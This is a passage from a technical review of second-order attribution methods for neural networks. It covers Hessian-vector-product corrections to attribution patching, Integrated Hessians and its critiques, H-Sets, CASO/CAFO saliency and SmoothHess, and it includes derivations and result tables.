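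The exception is Pythia-410M in the names task, where one step more than doubles the error. The activations there change so much that the quadratic term overshoots, as it did for the saturating functions earlier. With five steps, the error is slightly lower than with attribution patching. The best one-step result, on Gemma-2-2B in the years task, is also the least certain. According to a note under the original table, entries are missing because the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, which Gemma's tokenizer doesn't allow. It isn't clear how the other two entries in that row were possible.

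The correction works better on typical heads than on the most important ones. Over all heads in the general tests, it reduced the median relative error by 72 to 90 per cent, for example from 5.4 to 0.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also helped with other kinds of replacement. When Zhang and Wang swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the average error fell by 54 per cent on GPT-2 and 59 per cent on Pythia-410M.

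### Comparisons at equal cost

Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for five HVP steps, the same as for IG with ten gradients. With ten passes each, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the HVP steps did better on the other two.

According to the paper's abstract, the multi-step method matches or exceeds IG "at significantly lower compute". The main evidence is Pythia-410M on the names task, where five HVP steps had an error of 18.03 per cent and IG with 35 gradients had 18.47 per cent. But IG with only ten gradients had a lower error than either, 17.26 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show that curvature saves computation.

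In theory, IG should be more accurate than HVP steps for the same compute when the path is smooth. In the worked example, five HVP steps leave an error of 0.02, while ten gradients at evenly spaced midpoints leave 0.00125. The measured ties suggest that something else limits both methods. IG along one head's own path converges to that head's exact patching effect as the number of gradients grows, yet its error on facts is between 32 and 64 per cent with ten gradients. A difference between the intervention used to measure the true effects and the one used in the estimates could keep the error from falling further, but the paper doesn't discuss one.

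Integrated Hessians, which averages second derivatives along a path, had errors 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than five HVP steps did on all nine tasks. Zhang and Wang say this is because it gives δ'Hδ a weight of ¼, where the Taylor expansion needs ½. But for a quadratic function, the complete method of Janizek and colleagues does give a weight of ½, because its curvature term contributes ¼δ'Hδ and its average of the gradient along the path contributes another ¼δ'Hδ. The comparison therefore seems to use only part of Integrated Hessians.

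### Finding the heads in a circuit

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, the small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Better estimates matter most for components near the cutoff for inclusion. One head in GPT-2's fifth layer, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest true effect in the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly indicated that this estimate was unreliable. The HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

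With the correction, the 20 highest-ranked heads in this task were the 20 with the largest true effects. Attribution patching alone had found 19 of them. In GPT-2's years task, five HVP steps raised the overlap among the top five heads from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent. The correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. In the names task, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after.

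Zhang and Wang also scored the connections between components and tested the resulting circuits on a public benchmark. Scoring with five HVP steps beat attribution patching and a version of IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings.

### Curvature inside the component and after it

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinearity of the patched component. For a neuron with input z and activation function h, they compared the second derivative of the target score with the local curvature h″(z). The score's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger across three models, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with ½h″(z)δ² gave errors above 750 per cent.

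This comparison leaves out a factor. If s is the slope of the target score with respect to the neuron's output, and c is the corresponding second derivative, the chain rule gives

d²f/dz² = s·h″(z) + c·h′(z)².

The local contribution is s·h″(z), and s differs between neurons in size and sign, so a low correlation with h″(z) alone doesn't show that local curvature is unimportant.

Other results in the same paper suggest that it matters a lot for neurons. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2 per cent for neuron inputs but only 4.3 per cent for neuron outputs. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output with the matching value, so the activation function must account for most of the difference. Multiplying s by the actual change in output, h(z + δ) − h(z), avoids this error. That estimate uses no second derivatives and is more accurate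 than the HVP correction at the neuron's input, which still had an error of 11.7 per cent. Kramár and colleagues use the same approach for queries and keys when they recompute the attention softmax.

Zhang and Wang's argument is stronger for attention heads, where they replace the head's output, so all the curvature must come from later computation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching did not become more accurate when normalisation layers, an obvious possible source of this curvature, were removed from GPT-2 Small.

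### One product for every component

Running the model with a component patched gives the component's exact effect in one forward pass, while an HVP takes a forward pass and two backward passes and gives only an approximation. Using a separate HVP to correct each component's estimate is therefore pointless unless exact patching is impractical for some other reason. The correction saves computation only if one HVP can correct the estimates for many components.

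Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut in an appendix. They compute a single product for the changes in all components together and read off each component's part. But with δⱼ as the change in component j, the part for component i is

½Σⱼ δᵢ'Hᵢⱼδⱼ,

which includes its interactions with every other component. The correction for patching component i alone is only the term with j = i. For the product xy, patching either component alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, yet the joint product assigns ½ to each.

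This affects the claim that only the HVP method is feasible on large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because it needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the model's 1,024 heads. Running five HVP steps separately for each head would take the same number of passes. The joint product takes far fewer but measures a different quantity.

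In a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the root of the summed squares of its interactions, using Qwen3-8B on the names task. For the median head, the interactions were 5.8 times as large as the head's own curvature when the calculation covered 32 heads, and 77.2 times as large when it covered all 1,152. Giving the components random signs makes the interactions average out to zero, as with the shared probes described earlier. But at a ratio of 77.2, eight probes on one prompt still leave a standard error about 27 times the head's own curvature.

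### Exact measurements as an alternative

The follow-up also timed the HVP correction against exact patches on Gemma-2-9B. A layer has 14,336 neurons, and the HVP methods corrected the 256 with the largest estimated effects. The table gives results for the names task, with error measured as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
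| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| One HVP step for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five HVP steps for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Five HVP steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, partly because exact patches are easy to batch. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues ran exact patches 16 at a time and HVPs one by one, and a single HVP took about as long as 15 patches. The small improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence about the HVP method, because the other 14,080 neurons kept their original estimates.

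Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' method, corrects attribution patching without second derivatives. It patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates, takes the median error of attribution patching on them, and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. This correction works because many errors within a prompt have the same sign. Guided-AP also uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

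Erramilli tested an even simpler correction in a small transformer, where large interventions had smaller effects than the gradient predicted. Multiplying all the gradient estimates by one factor, fitted to finite interventions, raised the R² on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960. Fitting the factor to only eight interventions still gave an R² of 0.948.

### Swapping one input token for another

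For input embeddings, δ is the difference between two entries in the embedding table. If e is the current embedding of token i and e′ is its replacement, the predicted change in the target score is

gᵢ·(e′ − e) + ½(e′ − e)'Hᵢᵢ(e′ − e).

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the first term to divide a reward model's score for a reasoning step among the tokens in that step. They define a token's influence as the fall in reward when a padding token replaces it, and estimate it as gᵢ·(e − e_pad). This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas measuring the influence exactly takes another forward pass for each token. They chose the padding token because it has a real embedding that the reward model has seen before. Adding curvature to their estimate would mean subtracting ½(e − e_pad)'Hᵢᵢ(e − e_pad), because they define influence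 as a fall in the score.

The second-order expansion may be less accurate for embeddings than for later activations. In GPT-2, the cubic error bound failed mostly in the first layer, where the Hessian's estimated rate of change had a median of 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the estimated rate did not decline steadily with depth. Zhang and Wang measured attention heads, so their results are only indirect evidence about embeddings, which enter the network before the first layer.

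A Hessian-vector product (HVP) along e′ − e, the difference between the replacement and original embeddings, has no sampling noise, unlike an estimate from random probes. Half its dot product with e′ − e gives a signed second-order change in the target score. This value applies only to that replacement, whereas the Hessian's trace or norm is the same for every replacement.

Scoring a token without choosing a single replacement requires averaging over a set of possible replacements. The average curvature term is ½tr(HᵢᵢC), where C is the average of δδ' and δ = e′ − e. In general, this is proportional to tr(Hᵢᵢ) only if the replacements spread equally in all directions from the current embedding, which is unlikely in a real vocabulary. Using plausible replacement tokens as the probe vectors would estimate the average curvature term directly.

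For a single swap, running the model on the changed prompt is faster than an HVP and gives the exact answer. The HVP is more useful for interactions, because the same product also applies the cross blocks between token i and every other token. If token j changes by δⱼ, the dot product of δⱼ with the HVP's entries for token j estimates the interaction between the two replacements. In a prompt of 512 tokens with ten candidate replacements at each of the other positions, one HVP gives estimates for 5,110 pairs. Measuring them exactly would take a forward pass for each pair, plus the passes for the single replacements.

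If only a few pairs interact, choosing directions well can further reduce the number of HVPs needed. Erramilli tested this on an artificial function of 64 components with two main effects and two pair interactions among 2,016 possible pairs. At one intervention size, the gradient and 12 designed HVPs were enough to find the pairs and accurately predict the effects of new interventions. A larger intervention size required 24 HVPs. Using only forward evaluations required 64 measurements at the first size and 72 at the second. The function was exactly quadratic, so its Hessian was the same everywhere. In a transformer, the Hessian changes along the path, and Erramilli notes that predicting a finite change then requires either averaging the curvature over the path or calibrating it with real interventions.

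## Integrated Hessians: curvature along a path, for pairs of tokens

A Hessian-vector product can estimate the interaction between two token replacements at one point, but in a transformer that interaction may change on the way from one embedding to another. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2020, averages second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline prompt to the real one. It produces a table with one number for every pair of tokens, using the cross blocks that HETA's main estimator leaves out. (Pramanik and colleagues assume in their additivity argument that these blocks are negligible.)

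### Integrated Gradients applied to itself

Let δᵢ = eᵢ − bᵢ be the change in token i's embedding from the baseline B to the input X. The token's IG score is then

φᵢ(X) = δᵢ·∫₀¹ gᵢ(B + α(X − B)) dα.

This score is itself a smooth function of the whole prompt. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply IG a second time, with φᵢ in place of the target score, to find how much token j contributed to token i's score. For two different tokens, the derivation has three steps:

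1. Differentiate φᵢ with respect to eⱼ. Moving eⱼ shifts the path point at position α by only α times as much, so the derivative is ∫₀¹ αHⱼᵢδᵢ dα.
2. Evaluate this derivative a fraction β of the way from B to X. The change in token i is only βδᵢ there, and the Hessian is taken at B + αβ(X − B).
3. Take the dot product with δⱼ and average over β.

The result is

Γᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ δᵢ'Hᵢⱼδⱼ dα dβ.

When i = j, the factor δᵢ in φᵢ also depends on the variable of differentiation, so the product rule adds a gradient term:

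Γᵢᵢ = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ (δᵢ·gᵢ + αβ δᵢ'Hᵢᵢδᵢ) dα dβ.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives the same formulas by treating attribution as an operator and applying it twice. Applying it a third time gives scores for triples.

By completeness, the scores in row i of the table sum to φᵢ(X) − φᵢ(B), and φᵢ(B) is zero because δᵢ is zero at the baseline. Each row therefore sums to that token's IG score, and the whole table sums to the change in output, f(X) − f(B). The table is also symmetric. If the target score is a sum of separate functions of each token, every off-diagonal entry is zero and the diagonal entries are the IG scores.

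Both integrals depend on α and β only through their product t, so they reduce to a single integral:

Γᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) δᵢ'Hᵢⱼ(B + t(X − B))δⱼ dt.

The weight −t ln t is zero at both ends of the path and largest at t = 0.37, so Integrated Hessians gives no weight to the Hessian at the input, which HETA uses. Using the Hessian along the path helps when the function is flat at the input. Janizek and colleagues show this with a network trained on XOR, which outputs a high value when exactly one of two features is on. The output levels off around all four data points, so the Hessian there is zero, but the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the curved region, and Integrated Hessians detects a negative interaction.

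### How a product's credit is shared

For f = xy, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so each off-diagonal entry is the integral of αβ, which is ¼. The diagonal entries also include a first-derivative term, which is all that remains because their second derivatives are zero. The first derivative with respect to x is y, which equals αβ on the path, and the same holds with x and y swapped, so these entries are also ¼. The four entries sum to 1, the change in output, and each row sums to ½, the IG score for that input.

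Integrated Hessians assigns half of the credit to the tokens individually, although moving either one alone does not change the output. The table compares this split with the interaction computed directly as f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

| Function | x alone | y alone | Both off-diagonal entries | Sum | Direct interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| xy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
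| x²y | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| x¹⁰⁰y | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y − 2xy (XOR) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) makes this its main criticism of the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the directly evaluated interaction, with all other features at the baseline, the synergy of the pair. They argue that if a function consists only of the synergy between two features, a method for scoring pairs should give that pair all the credit. Integrated Hessians instead gives some of the credit to the individual features. For a product of powers in which feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to M, the pair gets a share of 2mᵢmⱼ/M² and feature i alone gets mᵢ²/M². The pair's share is therefore at most one half, and it shrinks as the exponents become more unequal.

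Their fix, the augmented Integrated Hessian, assigns the effects of single features and the synergies of pairs directly. It uses Integrated Hessians only to divide up the remaining effects, which involve three or more features. In the table, the pair would then receive the full direct interaction in every row. However, this method adds a great deal of computation. Finding the remainder for tokens i and j requires subtracting the Integrated Hessian of their synergy, which is computed along a separate path with every other token at its baseline. A 512-token prompt has 130,816 pairs, so 50 points per path would take about 6.5 million HVPs.

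Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose Sum of Powers, which never assigns credit for a larger interaction to single features. For the product xyz, it gives each of the three pairs a third of the credit, whereas Integrated Hessians (augmented or not) gives each pair two ninths and each feature one ninth. They don't name a best method, because different uses call for different rules.

This makes two statements in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* doubtful. The taxonomy credits Janizek and colleagues with proving that Integrated Hessians is the only method consistent with IG's axioms, but their 2020 paper proves only that the method satisfies its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do prove a uniqueness result, but it assumes the rule for dividing products of powers, which they criticise. The taxonomy also says that the Shapley-Taylor index, a game-theoretic score for pairs, approximates Integrated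 Hessians. For the function xy, the index gives the pair 1 and Integrated Hessians gives it ½, a difference that more sampling wouldn't remove.

IG's baseline problem with text also affects all these scores, because measuring a synergy means running the model with all but two tokens blanked out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents missing features, and that methods of this kind may not suit those models.

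### Word pairs in a sentiment classifier

Janizek and colleagues applied the method to DistilBERT, a small transformer, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used a zero embedding as the baseline and 256 sample points. They also compared DistilBERT, which reached 91 per cent accuracy, with a simpler convolutional network, which reached 82 per cent.

The two models classified "this movie was not bad" differently. DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, with mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" had a negative score of its own but a large positive interaction with "funny".

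The method also detected saturation. DistilBERT's confidence that a review was negative was 99.81 per cent for "a bad movie" and 99.84 per cent for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The three extra adjectives could add almost nothing, so the adjectives interacted positively with one another, although each interacted negatively with "movie". A positive entry in this table therefore does not mean that two words jointly express praise.

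Some entries have no obvious explanation. "A good" had a negative interaction in one review, and "this english" had a positive one in another. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may be too limited, or that the model may have learned effects involving more than two words, which pairwise interactions can't separate. They chose these sentences as illustrations and didn't count how often the interactions made sense across the dataset.

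*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a more systematic test for language models. The test uses eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and prompts in which people have marked the interacting tokens. In one prompt, the question is whether a recipe containing honey butter suits a vegan guest. The test measures how many marked pairs appear among a method's highest-scoring pairs, and compares the result with a baseline that adds the two tokens' first-order scores. The comparison matters because two tokens can both be important without interacting. The test would also suit Integrated Hessians.

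### Tests against known interactions

The quantitative tests by Janizek and colleagues use small networks trained on artificial data. In one dataset, the label is a sum of products among five random features, such as 10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃. Another dataset replaces the products with minimum and maximum functions. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions. The "overall" columns average the size of each interaction over all examples, and the "per example" columns compare the scores within individual examples. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's direct interaction over all subsets of the other features.

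| Method | Products, overall | Products, per example | Min/max, overall | Min/max, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

The correlation of 0.008 probably reflects a missing multiplication by the inputs rather than the lack of averaging along a path. The Hessian of 10x₁x₂ has the same entry, 10, for every example, while the true contribution also depends on the values of x₁ and x₂. Multiplying the entry by those two values would give the contribution exactly, without a path. Janizek and colleagues do list the method as "Inputs * Hessian" at one point, but a correlation near zero is what one would expect if the multiplication were left out. A fair test of the path would compare Integrated Hessians with δᵢ'Hᵢⱼδⱼ at the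 input.

In the min/max results, even the best method was only weakly accurate at ranking the interactions within an example, although its overall ranking was perfect. The per-example result is the relevant one here because attribution for a language model usually concerns a single prompt.

Janizek and colleagues also trained a network on 20 interactions among ten features. They then added noise to the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did as well as a sampled version of the Shapley index and better than the other methods. They made one check against laboratory data, using a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The scores for Venetoclax and Artemisinin were higher in samples where laboratory measurements showed that the two drugs reinforced each other.

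Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, compared the average size of three interaction measures on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In units of 10⁻⁴, the raw Hessian gave 5.09, Integrated Hessians 0.81 and their own Shapley-based measure 5.76. They conclude that the three define different types of interaction. But much of the gap between Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-based measure follows from their definitions. For a pure product, the Shapley-based measure gives the whole interaction and a single Integrated Hessians entry Γᵢⱼ gives a quarter of it, which explains a factor of 4 of the observed 7. The raw Hessian has different units, because it isn't multiplied by the changes in the two pixels. The averages also can't show whether the measures rank pairs differently.

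### Replacing ReLU and choosing path points

For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function mentioned earlier, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), without retraining. Here β controls sharpness and is unrelated to the path position above. DistilBERT's GELU activations are already smooth, so they don't need replacing.

A large sharpness β keeps the smoothed network close to the original but concentrates the curvature in a narrow spike that widely spaced path points can miss. Softplus has a second derivative of β/4 at zero, and most of its curvature lies in a region whose width is proportional to 1/β. For a network with one layer and d input features, Janizek and colleagues show that the number of points needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to dβ²/ε. In practice, they found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and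 fewer than 300 for all. One can check whether a prompt needs more points by comparing the sum of the table with f(X) − f(B).

### Computation for one row and for the whole table

One HVP along δᵢ at each path point gives all of row i, because the product includes token i's cross blocks with every other token. The diagonal entry also depends on the gradient, which the HVP calculation already produces.

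With k path points, each row takes k HVPs and the whole table takes T·k, or 25,600 for 512 tokens and 50 points. Multiplying the Hessian by the whole change X − B would give only the row sums, which IG already provides from gradients alone.

Measuring synergies directly is a viable alternative. The table below gives the computation for a 512-token prompt in forward passes, counting each HVP as four.

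| Method | One row | Whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, 50 points | 200 | 102,400 |
| Integrated Hessians, 300 points | 1,200 | 614,400 |
| Direct synergies | 1,024 | 131,329 |

Integrated Hessians is most useful for one token's interactions, if 50 points are enough. For the whole table its advantage is small at this length, and with 300 points it takes more computation than direct measurement. It gains on longer prompts because the number of HVPs grows with T, while the number of pairs grows with T². Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in their timings, where their method was slower than others with few features and faster with many. The two approaches also answer different questions. A direct synergy keeps the other tokens at the baseline, whereas Integrated Hessians moves them all towards their real values together. (As a correction to attribution patching, the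 version that Zhang and Wang tested was less accurate than five HVP steps.)

### Finding groups with the Hessian and scoring them with gradients

*H-Sets*, published in April 2026, explains image classifiers. Even one table of pixel pairs would be enormous for an image, so the method computes only a few rows of the Hessian. A separate segmentation model first outlines regions of the image. Within a region, the method starts a group with the pixel that has the highest IG score. It computes that pixel's row of the Hessian, adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, and repeats this from the new pixels until the group reaches a size limit, usually 2,000 pixels. The explanation consists of five such groups.

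The method uses the Hessian only to select the groups. It scores them by averaging the absolute slope along a path for random subsets of each group, because Hessian values shrink where the network saturates. The selection rule accepts only entries above a positive threshold, so it ignores negative interactions like the one in XOR. Unlike the values from Integrated Hessians, the scores don't sum exactly to the change in output. Their sum can exceed that change because the slopes are absolute, although the paper claims it can't. For x(1 − x), the output is zero at both 0 and 1, but the average absolute slope between them is ½.

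The main test replaces the highest-scored pixels with estimates from their neighbours, and a larger fall in accuracy is better. *H-Sets* had the best result for all four networks on both datasets, ImageNet (general photographs) and CUB (birds), and led the next-best method by 0.01 to 0.05. It took 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for IG.

The ablations suggest that much of this success comes from the first-order starting points. The table shows the results of replacing the pixels with the highest IG scores with random pixels in the same regions.

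| Network and dataset | IG alone | H-Sets, IG starting points | H-Sets, random starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| VGG, CUB | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ResNet, CUB | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet, CUB | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| MobileNet, CUB | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

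With random starting points, the method did worse than plain IG in four of the eight cases. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect, with results between 0.37 and 0.41 on the one network tested. The main ablations also vary the segmentation and the number and size of the groups. None of them grows the groups without the Hessian, for example by adding the pixels with the next-highest IG scores, which would show how much the second derivatives contribute. All four networks are convolutional, and the paper leaves transformers, which divide an image into tokens, to future work.

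## Second-order saliency for image classifiers: small gains and zero Hessians

In 2019, Singla and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters, with and without a second-order term, the kind of comparison that *H-Sets* lacks. They found little difference for most images. But their main tests used a ReLU network, where the only curvature in the Hessian comes from the final softmax. Torop and colleagues later measured the curvature of ReLU networks themselves by smoothing them.

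### CASO and CAFO

Both of Singla and colleagues' methods look for the small change Δ to an image that most increases the loss. The loss is minus the log-probability of the predicted class, so this change makes the class less likely. CASO (context-aware second-order) maximises

g'Δ + ½Δ'HΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖²,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss. CAFO (context-aware first-order) leaves out the term with H. The sizes of the entries of the best Δ form the saliency map. The λ₂ penalty keeps the change small, and the λ₁ penalty sets many entries to exactly zero, which leaves a group of pixels.

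With λ₁ = 0, CAFO's answer is g/(2λ₂), which is gradient saliency apart from its scale. For CASO, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives g + HΔ − 2λ₂Δ = 0, so

Δ = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, CASO divides the gradient by 2λ₂ − μ instead of 2λ₂. This magnifies the gradient in the directions where the loss curves upward most. The objective has a single peak only if 2λ₂ exceeds L, the largest eigenvalue of H, so Singla and colleagues set 2λ₂ to L + 20.

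Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (1, 1), and H has eigenvalues of 30 and 10 along the two axes. Then 2λ₂ is 50 and the CASO scores are (1/20, 1/40). The first pixel scores twice as high as the second, although CAFO scores them equally.

### A closed form for the Hessian

In a ReLU network, the Hessian H of this loss is the Gauss-Newton part with its sign flipped, J'(diag(p) − pp')J. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so H has about 22.7 billion entries. Singla and colleagues compute its eigenvalues without forming it. They factor diag(p) − pp' as FF' and define B = J'F, which has one column for each of the 1,000 classes. Then H = BB', and the smaller matrix B'B has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying an eigenvector of B'B by B gives the matching eigenvector of H. The calculation took about 4.2 seconds for ResNet-50, a convolutional network,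 on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

### When the two maps agree

Singla and colleagues prove that CASO and CAFO give nearly parallel attributions when the predicted class is almost certain and there are many classes. The proof assumes that the other c − 1 classes each have probability ε. To first order in ε, the middle matrix then has one eigenvalue of cε, c − 2 eigenvalues of ε, and one of zero. J' maps the leading eigenvector to a multiple of g. If c is large, the term from this eigenvector dominates and H is approximately gg'/((c − 1)ε). The gradient is then an eigenvector of H, so CASO changes only its length.

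An exact formula shows what happens when the classes do not share the leftover probability equally. Let q be the total probability of all the other classes, and let C be the covariance matrix of their logit gradients, weighted by each class's share of q. Splitting the covariance over all classes into the target and the rest gives

H = ((1 − q)/q)gg' + qC.

The first term only rescales the gradient, so CASO can change the map only through C, which measures how the rival classes' gradients differ from one another. With two classes there is only one rival, so C is zero and the two maps are identical however confident the classifier is.

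With 1,000 classes, the Frobenius norm of the C term is about 3 per cent of that of the gg' term if the target is nearly certain, the other classes split the remaining probability equally, and all the logit gradients are orthogonal and equal in length. If only two rivals split the remaining probability equally, the figure is 33 per cent, so the number of plausible rivals matters more than the number of classes. When the target is unlikely, q is close to 1 and the factor (1 − q)/q is small, so C makes up most of the Hessian.

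### The ImageNet test

Singla and colleagues computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet images with ResNet-50, scaled them to the same length and measured the distance between them. The maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and often quite different when it was not. A second network, SE-ResNet-50, showed a similar trend. It uses sigmoids, which are smooth, in the small gates that rescale its channels, but the rest of the network uses ReLU.

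The agreement at high confidence may have a simpler cause than the theorem. In the two-pixel example, suppose the class probability gets so close to 1 that the gradient and Hessian both shrink a hundredfold. The eigenvalues are then 0.3 and 0.1, 2λ₂ is 20.3, and the two pixels' scores differ by only 1 per cent. The constant of 20 doesn't shrink with the Hessian, so at high enough confidence it makes CASO match CAFO whatever form the Hessian takes. The experiment also computed the maps with ten optimisation steps from Δ = 0. The first step points along g, so stopping early could make the maps more alike than they would be if fully optimised.

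The distance between two maps doesn't show which one is better. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful when the classifier's confidence is low, but they judged the maps only by eye. In those comparisons, the visible improvement came from the λ₁ penalty, which removes scattered noise. CAFO also includes this penalty.

### What carries over to a language model

The formula for H follows from algebra alone, so it also holds for the Gauss-Newton part in a transformer, both for the whole prompt and for each token's block. The formula implies that this part adds little to the gradient when one competing token has nearly all the remaining probability. The theorem's assumption can fail even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because a few plausible continuations often have most of the probability. When a text could continue in many ways, the target itself may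 be unlikely, in which case C dominates.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every curvature score. In the example with 1,000 equally likely rivals, C contributes very little to the Frobenius norm but about half of the trace, because its many small eigenvalues add up. The trace can therefore differ substantially from the squared gradient even when H is close to rank one in the theorem's sense.

Singla and colleagues' main result doesn't show whether curvature from attention or smooth activations would change an explanation, mainly because a transformer's logits are curved and nothing forces the gradient to be an eigenvector of their Hessians. The condition on λ₂ still works when the eigenvalues have mixed signs, since it involves only the largest one, but the closed form for H no longer holds. Finding L would take repeated Hessian-vector products.

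### Blurring a ReLU network

A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero except at the kinks between pieces. Torop and colleagues' method, SmoothHess, therefore uses the Hessian of the smoothed function h(x) = E[f(x + δ)], where each entry of the Gaussian noise δ has standard deviation σ. Estimating this Hessian requires only gradients of the original network.

The derivation has three steps:

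1. Because f has no jumps, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradient. Therefore ∇h(x) = ∫ ∇f(z)q(z − x) dz, where q is the density of the noise.
2. Only q now depends on x. Its gradient with respect to x is q(z − x)(z − x)/σ².
3. Substituting this and writing δ for z − x gives ∇²h(x) = E[δ∇f(x + δ)']/σ².

One estimates this by drawing n noise vectors, running backpropagation at each noisy input, averaging the products, and then averaging the resulting matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric.

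The formula is closely related to Stein's lemma, which states that E[δφ(x + δ)]/σ² = E[∇φ(x + δ)] for a sufficiently smooth function φ. The lemma doesn't apply when φ is the gradient of f, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks. If it did apply, the left side would equal the average of the network's Hessians, which is zero. Torop and colleagues prove that the left side instead equals the Hessian of the blurred function.

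A single ReLU at its kink shows the difference. The gradient is 1 when δ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so only positive values of δ contribute to the estimator's average, which is then divided by σ². The result is 0.40/σ, the curvature of the blurred ReLU, even though the second derivative is zero at every sampled point.

The same distinction matters for Smooth CASO, a version of CASO that averages the loss's gradient and Hessian over 50 noisy copies of the image. Torop and colleagues describe it as equivalent to using SmoothHess on the loss, but the two differ for a ReLU network. For example, suppose the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) with s = ReLU(x), evaluated at x = 0 with noise of standard deviation 0.15. The average of the loss's second derivatives is 0.12, but the second derivative of the averaged loss is −1.21, because the loss's slope drops from 0 to −0.5 at x = 0. The closed-form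 Hessian leaves out this drop, so the ResNet-50 comparison could not measure its effect.

### How many samples

For a function made of finitely many linear pieces in d dimensions, Torop and colleagues prove that the estimated Hessian is within ε of the true one, in its largest eigenvalue, with probability at least 1 − γ if

n ≥ (4/ε²)(C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))².

C and c are constants that depend on the network and the noise. The full bound has two such pairs and uses the larger result. The number of samples therefore grows in proportion to d and to 1/ε². For a 512-token prompt, d would be 2.1 million, but the bound doesn't give a sample count without values for the constants. The bound also covers the whole matrix, which is more than most token scores need.

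Much of the noise is easy to remove. If f is linear, its Hessian is zero, but each sample still gives δ∇f'/σ², whose entries grow as σ shrinks. Torop and colleagues found that adding the mirror image −δ of every noise vector can speed up convergence. Each pair then gives

δ(∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x − δ))'/(2σ²),

which is exactly zero for a linear function.

### The blur radius as a choice of scale

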